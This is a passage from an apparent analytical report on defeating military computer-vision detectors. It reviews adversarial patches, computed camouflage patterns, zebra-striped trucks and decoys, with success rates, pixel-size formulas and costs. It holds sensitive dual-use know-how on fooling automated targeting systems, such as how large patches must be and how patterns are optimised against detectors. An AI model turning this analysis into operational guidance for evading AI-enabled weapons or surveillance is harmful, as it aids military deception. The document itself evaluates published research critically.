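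The patch produces many false boxes because Hartnett and colleagues chose an attack that increases the detector's total error, and adding false boxes is an easy way to do that. They acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on a vehicle one wants to hide, because the false boxes will appear on top of it. They put the patch on a vehicle anyway so they could film it against many backgrounds.

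For the physical test, the team printed patches on matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. A drone photographer filmed 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (120 metres). The team's two publications differ on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues write that the patches distracted the detectors until the drone rose above about 100 feet, and their example from that height shows two detection boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The accounts are compatible if "distracted" means that boxes split or shifted. It would be too generous to say that the patches worked at low altitude, because neither publication describes the Jeep as disappearing.

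The prints most likely failed because they were too small. In satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, a patch 160 pixels across covers a square 48 metres wide. The team printed that patch at 1.2 metres, one fortieth of the width. When they digitally shrank a patch to 89.5 percent of its design size, it stopped working. With an 84-degree lens and ordinary high-definition video, a drone would have to hover about 8 metres above the Jeep for the print to span 160 pixels. At 100 feet the print would span about 43 pixels, and at 400 feet about 11. The printed patches did produce false boxes when the team photographed them up close with a phone, which supports this explanation.

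Designing for several sizes at once might have helped, but the team tried this with only one patch, which performed no better. The trial therefore shows how badly a patch can fail at the wrong scale, but it is weaker evidence of how well a patch would work if designed for its printed size and the camera's height.

### Cars on a street and in a car park

Du and colleagues tested printed patches on cars under conditions that favoured the deceiver. They attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and computed each patch from pictures of the place where they would test it. One site was a side street viewed from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other was a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres. They put A0 sheets on the roofs of three cars. On the street they also laid three strips, each 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres, on the ground around a car, an arrangement that a driver can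 park inside without altering the vehicle.

| Site and height | Printed patch | Drop in average score | Drop from a random pattern, added by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Roof | 66–80% | 29% |
| Street, 40 m | Ground strips | 25–57% | 22% |
| Car park, 60 m | Roof | 25–79% | 51% |

The team applied a random pattern by computer but did not print one, so the last column is only a rough substitute for a size-matched control. On the street, the roof patches clearly lowered scores more than just covering part of the car would, and they worked on both moving and parked cars. The car park results are much less convincing because the scores of two of the three cars fell by 25 and 49 percent, no more than with the random pattern.

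Lowering a detector's score for a car does not always hide the car. Suppose the detector gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports everything above 0.5. An 80 percent drop leaves a score of 0.18, so the detector no longer reports the car, but a 25 percent drop leaves about 0.68, which is still high enough to report.

The strips outperformed the roof patch in digital tests but did worse in print. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. Anyone choosing between them from digital tests alone would have printed nearly twice the area for a less effective design.

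Woo and Lee repeated the digital tests on the street pictures. The roof patch cut mean average precision from 56 to 6, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20. Covering the roof with any busy pattern thus accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost.

Woo and Lee also include a table of physical results, but the measurements are Du and colleagues'. The caption cites the earlier paper, and all 11 values are identical. Du and colleagues filmed 1,084 frames of the car park with patches and 1,042 without, and Woo and Lee report the same total, 2,126. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical performance, but the table adds no new trial, and the trial it reprints is the most favourable to patches.

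### A simulated city and two die-cast models

Shrestha and colleagues tested more models than the other teams and compared every patch with a control. They rendered aerial pictures of a simulated city, designed patches using seven vehicles, and tested them on a box truck and two pickups not used in the design. The simulated camera was at heights of 19 to 63 metres for these tests. Each patch was 2 metres square, used a limited set of colours and had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. The control was the original marking at the same size.

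The team computed two patches against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, then tried them on other models. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the better patch on each model.

| Model | Type | Patch | Control | Net success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8 | 17.3 | 59.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7 | 0.1 | 12.7 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
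| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| FCOS | Detector | 6.8 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The 59.6 percent for DeepLabv3 is less impressive than it looks, because that model found only 27 percent of the vehicles without a patch. The result for SegFormer-B0, the other segmentation model, depends heavily on the choice of control. A plain grey square of the same size defeated it in 8.2 percent of cases, only 4.5 percentage points less than the computed pattern.

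The patches barely affected the detectors, even though the designers had full access to RetinaNet. At the prices above, a 2-metre decal would cost $230 per truck for vinyl, backing and labour, and a first round for 40 trucks would cost $21,100, including design. A net success rate of 2.6 percent would hide about one more of the 40 trucks in any given picture.

A more garish patch might work better. In a separate test at the same size, an unconstrained pattern defeated SegFormer-B0 in 56 percent of pictures taken from almost directly above. A pattern with the cargo design and colour limits did so in 22 percent, even though the software ran twice as many steps to produce it. Du and colleagues got better results, perhaps partly because they had no such design to follow and tuned each patch to its site.

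For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put small printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each from the same position with and without the decal. Reducing the vehicle's size and its distance from the camera by the same factor doesn't change how large the vehicle appears in the image, so a photograph taken across a table can substitute for one taken from a drone. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

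The 21 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13 percent, and the pairs came from only seven camera positions. Die-cast models also don't reproduce haze, movement or the way full-size paint reflects sunlight. The decal succeeded once, lowering the score from 0.57 to 0.36 in a photograph taken from a scaled height below the simulated range.

### Patch size and ground sample distance

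At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, Shrestha and colleagues' 2-metre decal spans about 36 pixels (2 ÷ 0.056). The decal's file was 256 pixels across, so each image pixel blended about seven file pixels in each direction, and any finer detail was lost.

The results on SegFormer-B0 indicate roughly how many pixels a patch needs. The widths in this table follow from the height and the simulated lens for pictures taken from almost directly above.

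| Height | Width of decal in the image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 4% |

Thirty-six pixels is close to the lower limit, and a deceiver who wants the patch to work most of the time should plan for 50 to 75 pixels. Each row is based on only 55 to 68 pictures, and the detectors resisted the patch at every height. The figures are best read as the minimum for a susceptible model.

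Zhang and colleagues claim that patches against long-range surveillance would have to be at least as large as football fields. The satellite images in RAND's experiment had a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, a patch must be 10.7 metres wide (0.30 × 35.7) to span 36 pixels, and about 23 metres wide to span 75. An American football field is 49 metres wide and 110 metres long, so the claim overstates the width by a factor of between two and five. However, RAND's own patch needed 160 pixels, or 48 metres, which is almost exactly the width of a field and may be the source of the comparison.

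The claim is more accurate for coarser images. The prices in the next table cover only printing, at $40 a square metre.

| Ground sample distance | 36 pixels | 75 pixels | 160 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cm | 2.0 m ($160) | 4.2 m ($710) | 9.0 m ($3,200) |
| 15 cm | 5.4 m ($1,100) | 11 m ($5,100) | 24 m ($23,000) |
| 30 cm | 10.7 m ($4,600) | 23 m ($20,000) | 48 m ($92,000) |
| 1 m | 36 m ($51,000) | 75 m ($225,000) | 160 m ($1 million) |

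Doubling the ground sample distance doubles the width of the patch and quadruples the cost of printing it:

printing cost = price per square metre × (pixels needed × ground sample distance)²

Altitude affects the cost only through the ground sample distance, which also depends on the camera:

ground sample distance = height × width of one sensor pixel ÷ focal length

The simulated camera had sensor pixels 4.82 micrometres wide and a focal length of 3.43 millimetres, which gives 5.6 centimetres per pixel at 40 metres. The same sensor with a focal length of 66 centimetres would give the same resolution from an aircraft at 25,000 feet (7,600 metres). Ignoring haze, a 2-metre patch would look as detailed from that aircraft as from the drone at 40 metres. A limit such as "patches stop working above 100 feet" therefore applies only to one camera and one print. A better lens helps an analyst recognise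 a vehicle, but it also captures more of the patch's pattern for the detector to process.

RAND's practical conclusion still holds for most vehicles after the correction. A truck is about 2.5 metres wide, so a 10.7-metre patch would not fit on its roof. The crew could stretch the sheet over the truck like a tent, but a plain tarpaulin of the same size would also hide it, with no design cost or knowledge of the model.

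Hiding parked aircraft is a more plausible use, because they are large and stand on paved ground that an air force can paint. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) chose aircraft as the targets to hide. *CBA* (2023) criticizes earlier patches for having to cover part of the target, and places its pattern in the background instead. A bomber 50 metres across could stand beside or on top of a 23-metre pattern without being altered. The deceiver would still have to test whether the pattern hides the aircraft better than plain paint covering the same area.

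### Military uses at short range

The evidence for patches comes from distances of a few tens of metres. Du and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's scores by up to 80 percent at 40 metres and 79 percent at 60 metres. Xie and colleagues' patterned umbrella fooled commercial tracking drones at up to 20 metres. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the decal defeated SegFormer-B0 in more than two thirds of near-vertical pictures taken from below 30 metres. These results are strong enough that a buyer should not dismiss patches for systems that work at such distances, even though the umbrella and the decal were tested against a tracker and a segmentation model rather than object detectors.

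An attack drone is within this range only briefly, during its final approach. Through a camera like the simulated one, a 2-metre patch is 14 pixels wide at 100 metres and 47 pixels wide at 30 metres. By then the drone is about a second from impact and has usually locked on. A patch is more likely to work against software that is still choosing where to aim, as in the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia.

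The angle of approach matters as much as the distance. Across all heights, the decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 29 percent in views within 10 degrees of vertical to 1 percent between 50 and 60 degrees, and to zero beyond that. A drone descending at 30 degrees to the ground views the roof from 60 degrees off vertical, so a roof patch would do almost nothing. The crew would also need patterns on the sides, which is closer to painting the whole vehicle.

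A patch has its best chance against a small quadcopter that hovers over parked vehicles to inspect them or drop grenades, because the drone looks almost straight down from a few tens of metres and may stay there for minutes. This applies mainly where software screens the video from dozens of such drones, since a pilot watching the screen would notice a bright square on a roof. A reconnaissance drone that zooms in from much farther away can produce equally detailed images, so a buyer should specify patch tests in centimetres per pixel and degrees from vertical, and treat flying height as secondary.

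## Estimating the cost of camouflage paint, patterns and nets

Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle works from more angles than a roof patch but takes far more material. A crew can tie branches to a truck without knowing anything about the enemy's model, but designing a computed pattern requires access to that model or a good surrogate.

### Boxes, branches and tyres

The best-known case of improvised concealment is a test described by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military, had built a system to detect people. Its engineers spent six days refining the software while US Marines walked around in front of it. They then placed the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. It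 detected none of them, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who crept up under a cardboard box, and one who disguised himself with fir branches.

The materials cost almost nothing, but the Marines had supplied the training data themselves and knew that it showed people walking, an advantage few enemies would have. Eight attempts is also a very small sample. Two men under one box don't count as independent attempts, and even eight independent attempts would be compatible with a system that detects up to 31 percent of such approaches. A guard watching the same scene would presumably have noticed a box crossing the road.

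Russia began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) includes a satellite photograph of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. The tyres were probably meant to confuse missiles and drones that find their target by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture (image matching). In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

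Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose in putting tyres on its aircraft, but she was describing only models that look for aircraft from above, and she gave no failure rate. An image-matching missile may instead fail because its stored picture shows bare wings, and its owner could replace that picture with a newer one. The tyres did not fool the people who studied the satellite photographs.

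Old tyres are free, but the ground crew has to remove them before each flight. If a bomber takes 200 tyres and one person can place or remove one a minute, putting them on and taking them off takes almost seven person-hours per flight. An air force could accept that for an aircraft that flies once a week, but hardly for one on alert.

### Ordinary camouflage against a current detector

There is some evidence that the branches and nets armies have long used to hide vehicles from people also hinder detectors. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, mainly from the Dutch defence research institute TNO, tested Grounding DINO, the detector that looks for whatever the user types. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It did substantially worse on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles: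 93 with foliage, 141 with nets, and 69 with multispectral covers, which are also designed to hide heat or radar signatures.

The team also used image-editing software to add camouflage to copies of the training pictures. When they retrained the detector on these, mean average precision rose by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and by 14.4 points for vehicles under nets. Foliage had therefore probably lowered precision by about 20 points or more, unless the added pictures also improved recognition in general. The gain for multispectral covers was only 4.4 points because they were hard to draw convincingly with the software, so the added pictures helped the detector less. The smaller gain is therefore not evidence that these covers are weaker camouflage.

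Most of the lost points came from the detector confusing similar vehicle types. The photographs were mainly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, but six of the seven types in the camouflage test have a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. A drone ordered to attack any tank would still target a Leopard 2 misidentified as an M1A2. The comparison is also imperfect because the team collected the camouflaged pictures from the web instead of photographing the same vehicles with and without camouflage. The detector had 24 training pictures per type, so it may have been easier to confuse than one trained on a large military archive.

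Movement weakens ordinary camouflage. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) filmed a person in a Dutch woodland camouflage suit walking through a forest for 59 seconds. YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, found the person in the vast majority of frames, although it examined each frame separately and so could not use movement as a clue. The person was hardest to find when kneeling or partly behind a tree. The team counted even very low confidence scores as detections, so a system with a stricter threshold would have missed the person in more frames.

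### Prices, set-up and upkeep

Contract values are a poor guide to the price of a net. In 2018 the manufacturer Fibrotex announced a US Army contract, worth up to $480 million over ten years, for camouflage nets, but calculating a unit price from that maximum would require the number and size of the nets. The estimates below are therefore planning assumptions for a truck with 60 square metres of outer surface.

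Paint costs $10 a litre. A litre covers 10 square metres with one coat, and every painted surface needs two coats. White stripes cover half the truck. A simple 10-by-15-metre net costs $750, and its poles cost $150. Printed film costs $40 per square metre, the same as the vinyl for patches, and labour again costs $30 an hour. The crew replaces wilted branches every two days, moves the truck and its net once a day, and washes stripes or film once a week so that mud does not hide the pattern.

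| Method | Person-hours to fit | Materials | Labour in the first 30 days | Total per truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 1 | $0 | $450 | $450 |
| New coat of green paint | 10 | $120 | $300 | $420 |
| White stripes over green | 6 | $60 | $300 | $360 |
| Net on poles | 2, including removal | $900 | $1,800 | $2,700 |
| Printed film all over | 16 | $2,400 | $600 | $3,000 |

Branches are free, but after a month the labour of using them has cost more than paint. Labour also makes up two thirds of the cost of the net. If the truck stayed in one place all month, the net would cost only $960, which is why nets suit depots and prepared gun positions better than supply trucks. An army pays its soldiers anyway, so these hours mainly take time away from driving, repairing or sleeping. Military trucks usually leave the factory painted green, so they often don't need a new coat in that colour.

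The table leaves out the cost of designing a computed pattern for the film and the time a truck spends off the road while its paint dries. Multispectral nets would cost more than the simple net assumed here.

### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, as Ukraine was expanding its strikes on supply routes far behind the front, photographs of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. Newdick distinguishes two patterns: roughly straight stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres, and the painters seem to have applied white over dark green, black or both. According to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana, one Russian blogger wrote that the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses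 AI in its final approach.

The paint resembles the "dazzle" patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading. The stripes on a truck are meant instead to prevent software from recognising it as a truck. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy adds that Russian vehicles tend to share colours and markings, so models learn these along with the vehicles' shape.

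This explanation is plausible, but it does not predict how often a detector will fail. The stripes change the truck's colour and texture but not its outline, shadow or position on a road, so a model that relies mainly on shape might still find the truck. Humphreys also refers to a classifier, whereas a detector may still report a striped truck under the wrong label.

None of the reports gives a measured effect. The nearest measurement is for Woo and Lee's random, unoptimised pattern on car roofs, which sharply lowered a detector's precision. But that test used small cars viewed from above, and a Hornet may view a large truck from the side.

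Strike counts do not show whether stripes protect trucks either. In a later article, Euromaidan Press reports that the mapper Clément Molin found video evidence of 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in June and another 240 in the first week of July. The daily rate rose from 20 to 34, but more drones were flying, and the count does not separate striped trucks from plain ones. Even with separate counts, an analyst would need to know what share of the trucks on the same roads had stripes. If that share were 5 percent and stripes halved the risk, about 15 of the 600 trucks hit in June would have been striped, compared with 30 if stripes had no effect.

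The paint may also be of little use when a person checks the target. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation platform, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a human always authorises drone strikes. The Hornet's onboard software can identify possible targets in advance, and its operator then confirms or changes them. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, also describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators. Newdick therefore suggests that the paint is meant for the search phase, when software scans the landscape, and that it makes sense only where no person is likely to look at the video.

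Experts expect any one pattern to work only for a short time. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes Humphreys as saying that the model would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and make further retraining necessary. Software like that used by Stein and colleagues could probably generate many of those images. A retrained model might even use the stripes to detect vehicles, since, as Newdick points out, nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warns in the France 24 report that a model trained too aggressively on such patterns could flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

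An army might try stripes anyway because they are cheap. For a loaded truck worth $60,000, stripes that cost $360 in paint and labour pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of losing the truck by 0.6 percentage points. But if they increase that chance by the same amount, they cost the army another $360 per truck in expected losses. The decision therefore depends much more on whether stripes help or hurt than on their price.

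### Patterns computed for a whole vehicle

Computing a pattern for a whole vehicle starts with a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from photographs taken from several sides, as a cloud of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The software stores each ellipsoid's surface colour separately from the light falling on it, so the designer can show the same paint in sunshine or at dusk. Another model adjusts the background to match the light.

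The software then renders the vehicle from many positions and passes the pictures to a detector. For each picture, the software finds the box that best fits the vehicle and records the detector's confidence in the correct label. The loss is the sum of these scores. The software lowers the loss as it does for a flat patch, but now views from every side affect the same pattern. A colour on the door that lowers the detector's confidence from the left may raise it from the front, so the pattern has to be a compromise.

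Minimising the average loss can leave a few views from which the detector still finds the vehicle easily. Lou and colleagues therefore sample difficult views more often:

chance of choosing a view ∝ exp(loss for that view ÷ temperature)

At a temperature of 1, the value used here, a view with a loss of 0.9 has a 69 percent chance of being selected over a view with a loss of 0.1. Lowering the temperature would make selection favor the views with the highest loss even more. In simulation, weighting selection by loss reduced the average precision of six detectors from 9.7 to 6.8 out of 100. Average precision is the same score as mean average precision, but for a single class of object, here cars. The whole design took 20,000 rounds of eight pictures on a cluster with four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards.

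The table shows how well YOLOv3, the model the team used to design the pattern, detected a car with its original paint, with five earlier computed patterns and with the new one. The simulated pictures came from CARLA, a driving simulator. For the physical test, the team put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of each version.

| Pattern | Average precision in simulation | Average precision on the model car |
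|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 53 | 91 |
| DTA | 35 | 83 |
| ACTIVE | 19 | 33 |
| GRAC | 15 | 63 |
| GCAC | 12 | 56 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11 | 35 |
| R-PGA | 2 | 28 |

The new pattern performed best in both tests, but simulation predicted the order of the others poorly. Of the five earlier patterns, ACTIVE ranked fourth in simulation and first on the model car. GCAC, the method from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), performed better than ACTIVE in simulation but much worse when printed. A buyer who chose a pattern from simulated results alone could easily pay for the wrong one.

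Lou and colleagues compared the patterns with the original paint and with each other, but reported no results for a random pattern as a control. DTA is a rough substitute because it also covers the car with an unfamiliar pattern. It lowered average precision only from 91 to 83, and had almost no effect in low light. Unfamiliar colours alone therefore probably do not explain the fall to 28, and they may also do little to hide a striped truck.

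The new pattern transferred well to models of the same generation but poorly beyond it. In simulation, it cut the average precision of five other conventional detectors from 65 to 8 on average. The drop was far smaller for DINO (90 to 74) and GLIP (94 to 67), which were trained on much larger and more varied collections of pictures. The paper presents this as evidence that the attack compromises even advanced systems, but the pattern would give a truck driver little protection against a detector that still scores 74.

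*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) optimised a pattern against several detectors at once, printed it on matte film and applied it to a 1:18 model car. The attack success rate was 66 to 73 percent against three groups of detectors. At 30 frames a second, that would leave eight to ten correct detections per second. The paper also reports that a pattern designed for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus in simulation. If this holds for trucks, an army could use one design across a mixed fleet.

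None of these tests used a full-size vehicle. Lou and colleagues photographed their model car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real car, and their simulated camera was never more than 20 metres away. Reconnaissance drones usually stay much farther away. The model car also had no mud, dents, cargo or flapping tarpaulin.

A first design for a truck might cost $27,880 if the designer already has a suitable detector. That allows $6,000 for four graphics cards, $16,000 for four weeks of an engineer's time, $1,500 for photographing the truck, and $4,380 for fitting one truck with film and flying a drone over it. Covering 40 trucks at $2,880 each, not counting washing, would add $115,200, for a total of about $143,000. Material and fitting make up four fifths of the total, whereas most of the money for the roof patches went on design.

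Painting stripes on the same 40 trucks would cost $9,600. If the enemy's updates made each pattern useless after a month, repainting the stripes every month for a year would cost about $115,000, and replacing the film as often would cost about $1.7 million. A crew could spend less than film costs by stencilling a coarse version of the computed pattern, perhaps for $720 a truck. But simplifying a pattern can weaken it, as Shrestha and colleagues found when they limited the colours and design of their decals.

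A computed pattern can also look like ordinary dazzle paint. *CNCA* (2024) lets the designer describe a style in words, such as zebra stripes, graffiti or snakeskin, and the effect on the detector varied with the description. A photograph of a striped truck therefore cannot rule out that someone optimised the stripes, although the mixture of patterns on the Russian trucks looks more like improvisation.

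### When a pattern fools the model but not people

Van der Burg and colleagues compared how well people and the detector YOLOv4-tiny could spot camouflage. They pasted a person in different camouflage suits into photographs of a sandy heath and of Amsterdam, then measured the detector's confidence and how easily six people could find the figure. Over 64 pictures, the detector's confidence correlated with how conspicuous people found the figure (0.76). Suits in the colours of the background were harder for both the people and the detector to spot.

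The exception was a high-contrast pattern in the colours of the heath. The detector had trouble with it in both settings, especially at close range, probably because the pattern broke up the outline of the arms and legs. In the city, however, people found a figure in heath colours faster than one in city colours, taking 860 milliseconds on average compared with 935. There were only six observers, two of whom were authors, but the result supports the suspicion that a striking pattern can hide someone from software while making them easier for people to spot.

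A simple calculation shows how the effects combine. Let m be the chance that the detector reports a truck, and h the chance that a person notices a truck that the detector has missed:

chance of being found = m + (1 − m) × h

Suppose that m is 80 percent and h is 20 percent for a plain green truck, so the overall chance of detection is 84 percent. Stripes that reduce m to 50 percent lower that chance to 60 percent if h stays the same. But if the stripes raise h to 68 percent, they provide no benefit, and above that they make detection more likely. When one operator supervises several Hornets and looks only at what the software proposes, h may be close to zero, and stripes would then lower the chance from 80 to 50 percent. These figures are invented, but a buyer can measure m and h for a particular system and its operators.

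Some designers try to deceive the model without attracting attention. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles so that the vehicles resemble nearby grass, trees or buildings but keep their shape. Such a pattern might suit a vehicle parked at a known site, but a forest pattern would no longer match the surroundings once a truck drove into a town. A supply unit would need either a new pattern for each place or a compromise that matches none of them well, much like standard green paint.

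A truck can also blend in by looking like other traffic. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that the Russian military has disguised supply trucks as civilian vehicles since the zebra stripes appeared. The monitoring project Krymskyi Veter says this coincided with restrictions on freight traffic towards Crimea. The disguise works without knowledge of the enemy's model and may cost no more than a coat of paint and a different tarpaulin. Unlike stripes, it can deceive the operator as well as the software, but it makes drivers of real civilian trucks more likely to be attacked.

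## Estimating the cost of decoys

An army that cannot hide all its howitzers can deploy decoys to give the enemy more apparent targets. Armies did this long before computer vision. Finabel (2025), a European centre for cooperation between armies, describes the inflatable Sherman tanks that the Allies placed in south-east England in 1944 to suggest a landing at Calais. Drones have made decoys more attractive again. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), says that widespread aerial reconnaissance has made large equipment much harder to conceal.

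### Why a decoy needs little knowledge of the model

A detector trained on pictures of the M777 howitzer, a towed gun that Ukraine uses widely, has learned the features these guns share, such as a long barrel, two wheels and splayed legs. A replica with the same features matches what the detector was trained to report. The builder has to know what the gun looks like but doesn't need the model's weights, a surrogate model or even a guess at the detector's family. The builder may not need access to the real weapon either. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), one large Ukrainian company built a replica of the HIMARS, a US truck-mounted rocket launcher, just before Ukraine's forces received the real one.

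Keeping the model secret therefore does little to protect its owner against decoys. Retraining the model to resist decoys is also harder than retraining it to resist patches, because a model that ignores everything shaped like an M777 will miss the real guns too. The model has to learn some difference between steel and plywood that is still visible in the image.

Ground sample distance, the length of ground each pixel covers, determines how much detail the builder has to pay for. An M777 howitzer is about 10 metres long, so it spans 100 pixels at 10 centimetres per pixel and 10 pixels at one metre. Bolts and handwheels disappear at both resolutions, and at one metre per pixel nearly everything disappears except the outline and the shadow. A drone that comes closer to check will capture more detail.

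A good likeness can still fail. The detector may have learned to rely on the texture of painted steel, or on the truck that usually stands near a gun, and a builder with no access to the model cannot find this out. If a person reviews the detector's reports, the decoy has to pass two inspections:

chance that a decoy passes = d × a

Here d is the chance that the detector reports the decoy, and a is the chance that the reviewer accepts the report. If d is 90 percent and a is 30 percent, the decoy passes 27 percent of the time. A weapon that selects its own targets has no reviewer, so the decoy passes 90 percent of the time.

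Decoys that the reviewer rejects still make the detector less useful. Suppose an area contains 10 real guns and 40 replicas, and the detector reports 90 percent of each. Of its 45 reports, 36 are false, so only one in five leads to a real gun. That proportion of replicas is plausible. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that decoys make up at least half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine.

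### What each added feature costs

The simplest decoys are two-dimensional, like those the Russian manufacturer Rusbal sells to mislead observers in aircraft and satellites. A full-size painted silhouette of a fighter jet would cover perhaps 120 square metres and take 24 litres of paint, which would cost $240 at the paint prices assumed earlier for trucks. It would cast no shadow and would not look like a jet from a low angle.

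Printing adds detail to a decoy. *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (Kostina, 2025) relays a report by The Times that Britain is sending Ukraine printed models of tanks and air defence systems. One purpose is to make Russia overestimate how many weapons Britain has supplied. Printing can cost more than plywood, however. At the $40 per square metre assumed for patches, a sheet of 10 by 4 metres, large enough for a howitzer, would cost $1,600, about three times the price of a plywood gun.

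Small objects are cheap to imitate in three dimensions. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) mentions $30 fake launchers for the Stugna, a Ukrainian anti-tank weapon that is mainly a tube on a tripod. A shop mannequin might cost $100, and an old uniform stuffed with straw almost nothing. Russian forces began posing mannequins as mobile air defence teams along roads in occupied territory in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026).

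An inflatable decoy has the volume and shadow of a large object and packs into a small load, but its rounded edges are a weakness. Sandboxx describes Ukrainian drone footage of inflatable Russian T-72 tanks under a thin cover of branches, given away by their puffy turrets and hulls. Wood and pipe produce straighter lines. The Irish Times (2023) visited a workshop run by the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest, where workers built decoy howitzers from wood, foam and plastic tubing.

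Metinvest also adds metal to its replicas because, as Egypt Independent explains, plywood alone has the wrong heat signature. The company says its M777 replica costs less than $1,000 to make. The charity Reaktyvna Poshta pays $500–600 for a plain plywood version, so the metal and any other refinements probably add less than $500. Heaters, radar reflectors and radio transmitters raise the price further but help only if the enemy has sensors that detect them. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an exercise in which the US Army used inflatables and imitation radio traffic together.

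Movement is more expensive because the replica needs something to move it. A scrap car under a plywood body might cost $1,500, and somebody would have to drive it or fit remote controls. A cheaper way to simulate activity is to use a real weapon briefly. An officer of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that soldiers fire a real mortar, quickly remove it and leave a decoy in its place. An enemy who saw the shots would find what looks like a mortar where they came from.

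Drones are the decoys that move most convincingly. Russia sends unarmed foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones along with its armed Shaheds. Both decoys carry a lens that makes them look similar to a Shahed on radar, so they are meant to deceive radars and air defence crews more than camera-based detectors. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. But Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500. If a decoy costs close to $10,000, Ukraine can use up to three Stings against it and still spend less than Russia did.

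### Prices and where they come from

| Decoy | Price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stugna launcher | $30 | Euromaidan Press, on Ukrainian makers, 2024 |
| Chinese inflatable aircraft | A few hundred dollars | Vendors' online listings, 2026 |
| Plywood M777 | $500–600 | Charity that buys and supplies it |
| M777 with added metal | Under $1,000 | Manufacturer |
| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | Under $10,000 | Maurin, who makes other decoys, 2026 |

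The figure for Chinese inflatables appeared in news reports in several countries in late 2026, but much of the coverage repeats a single investigation by The Telegraph. Its journalists found the inflatables on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces, so the figure is what sellers ask for the cheapest models and may not be what the Russian army pays. The claim that some models imitate heat and radio signals comes from one manufacturer's advertising, that of Gauss. The Telegraph does say that earlier reports confirmed that Russia had used at least some Chinese decoys.

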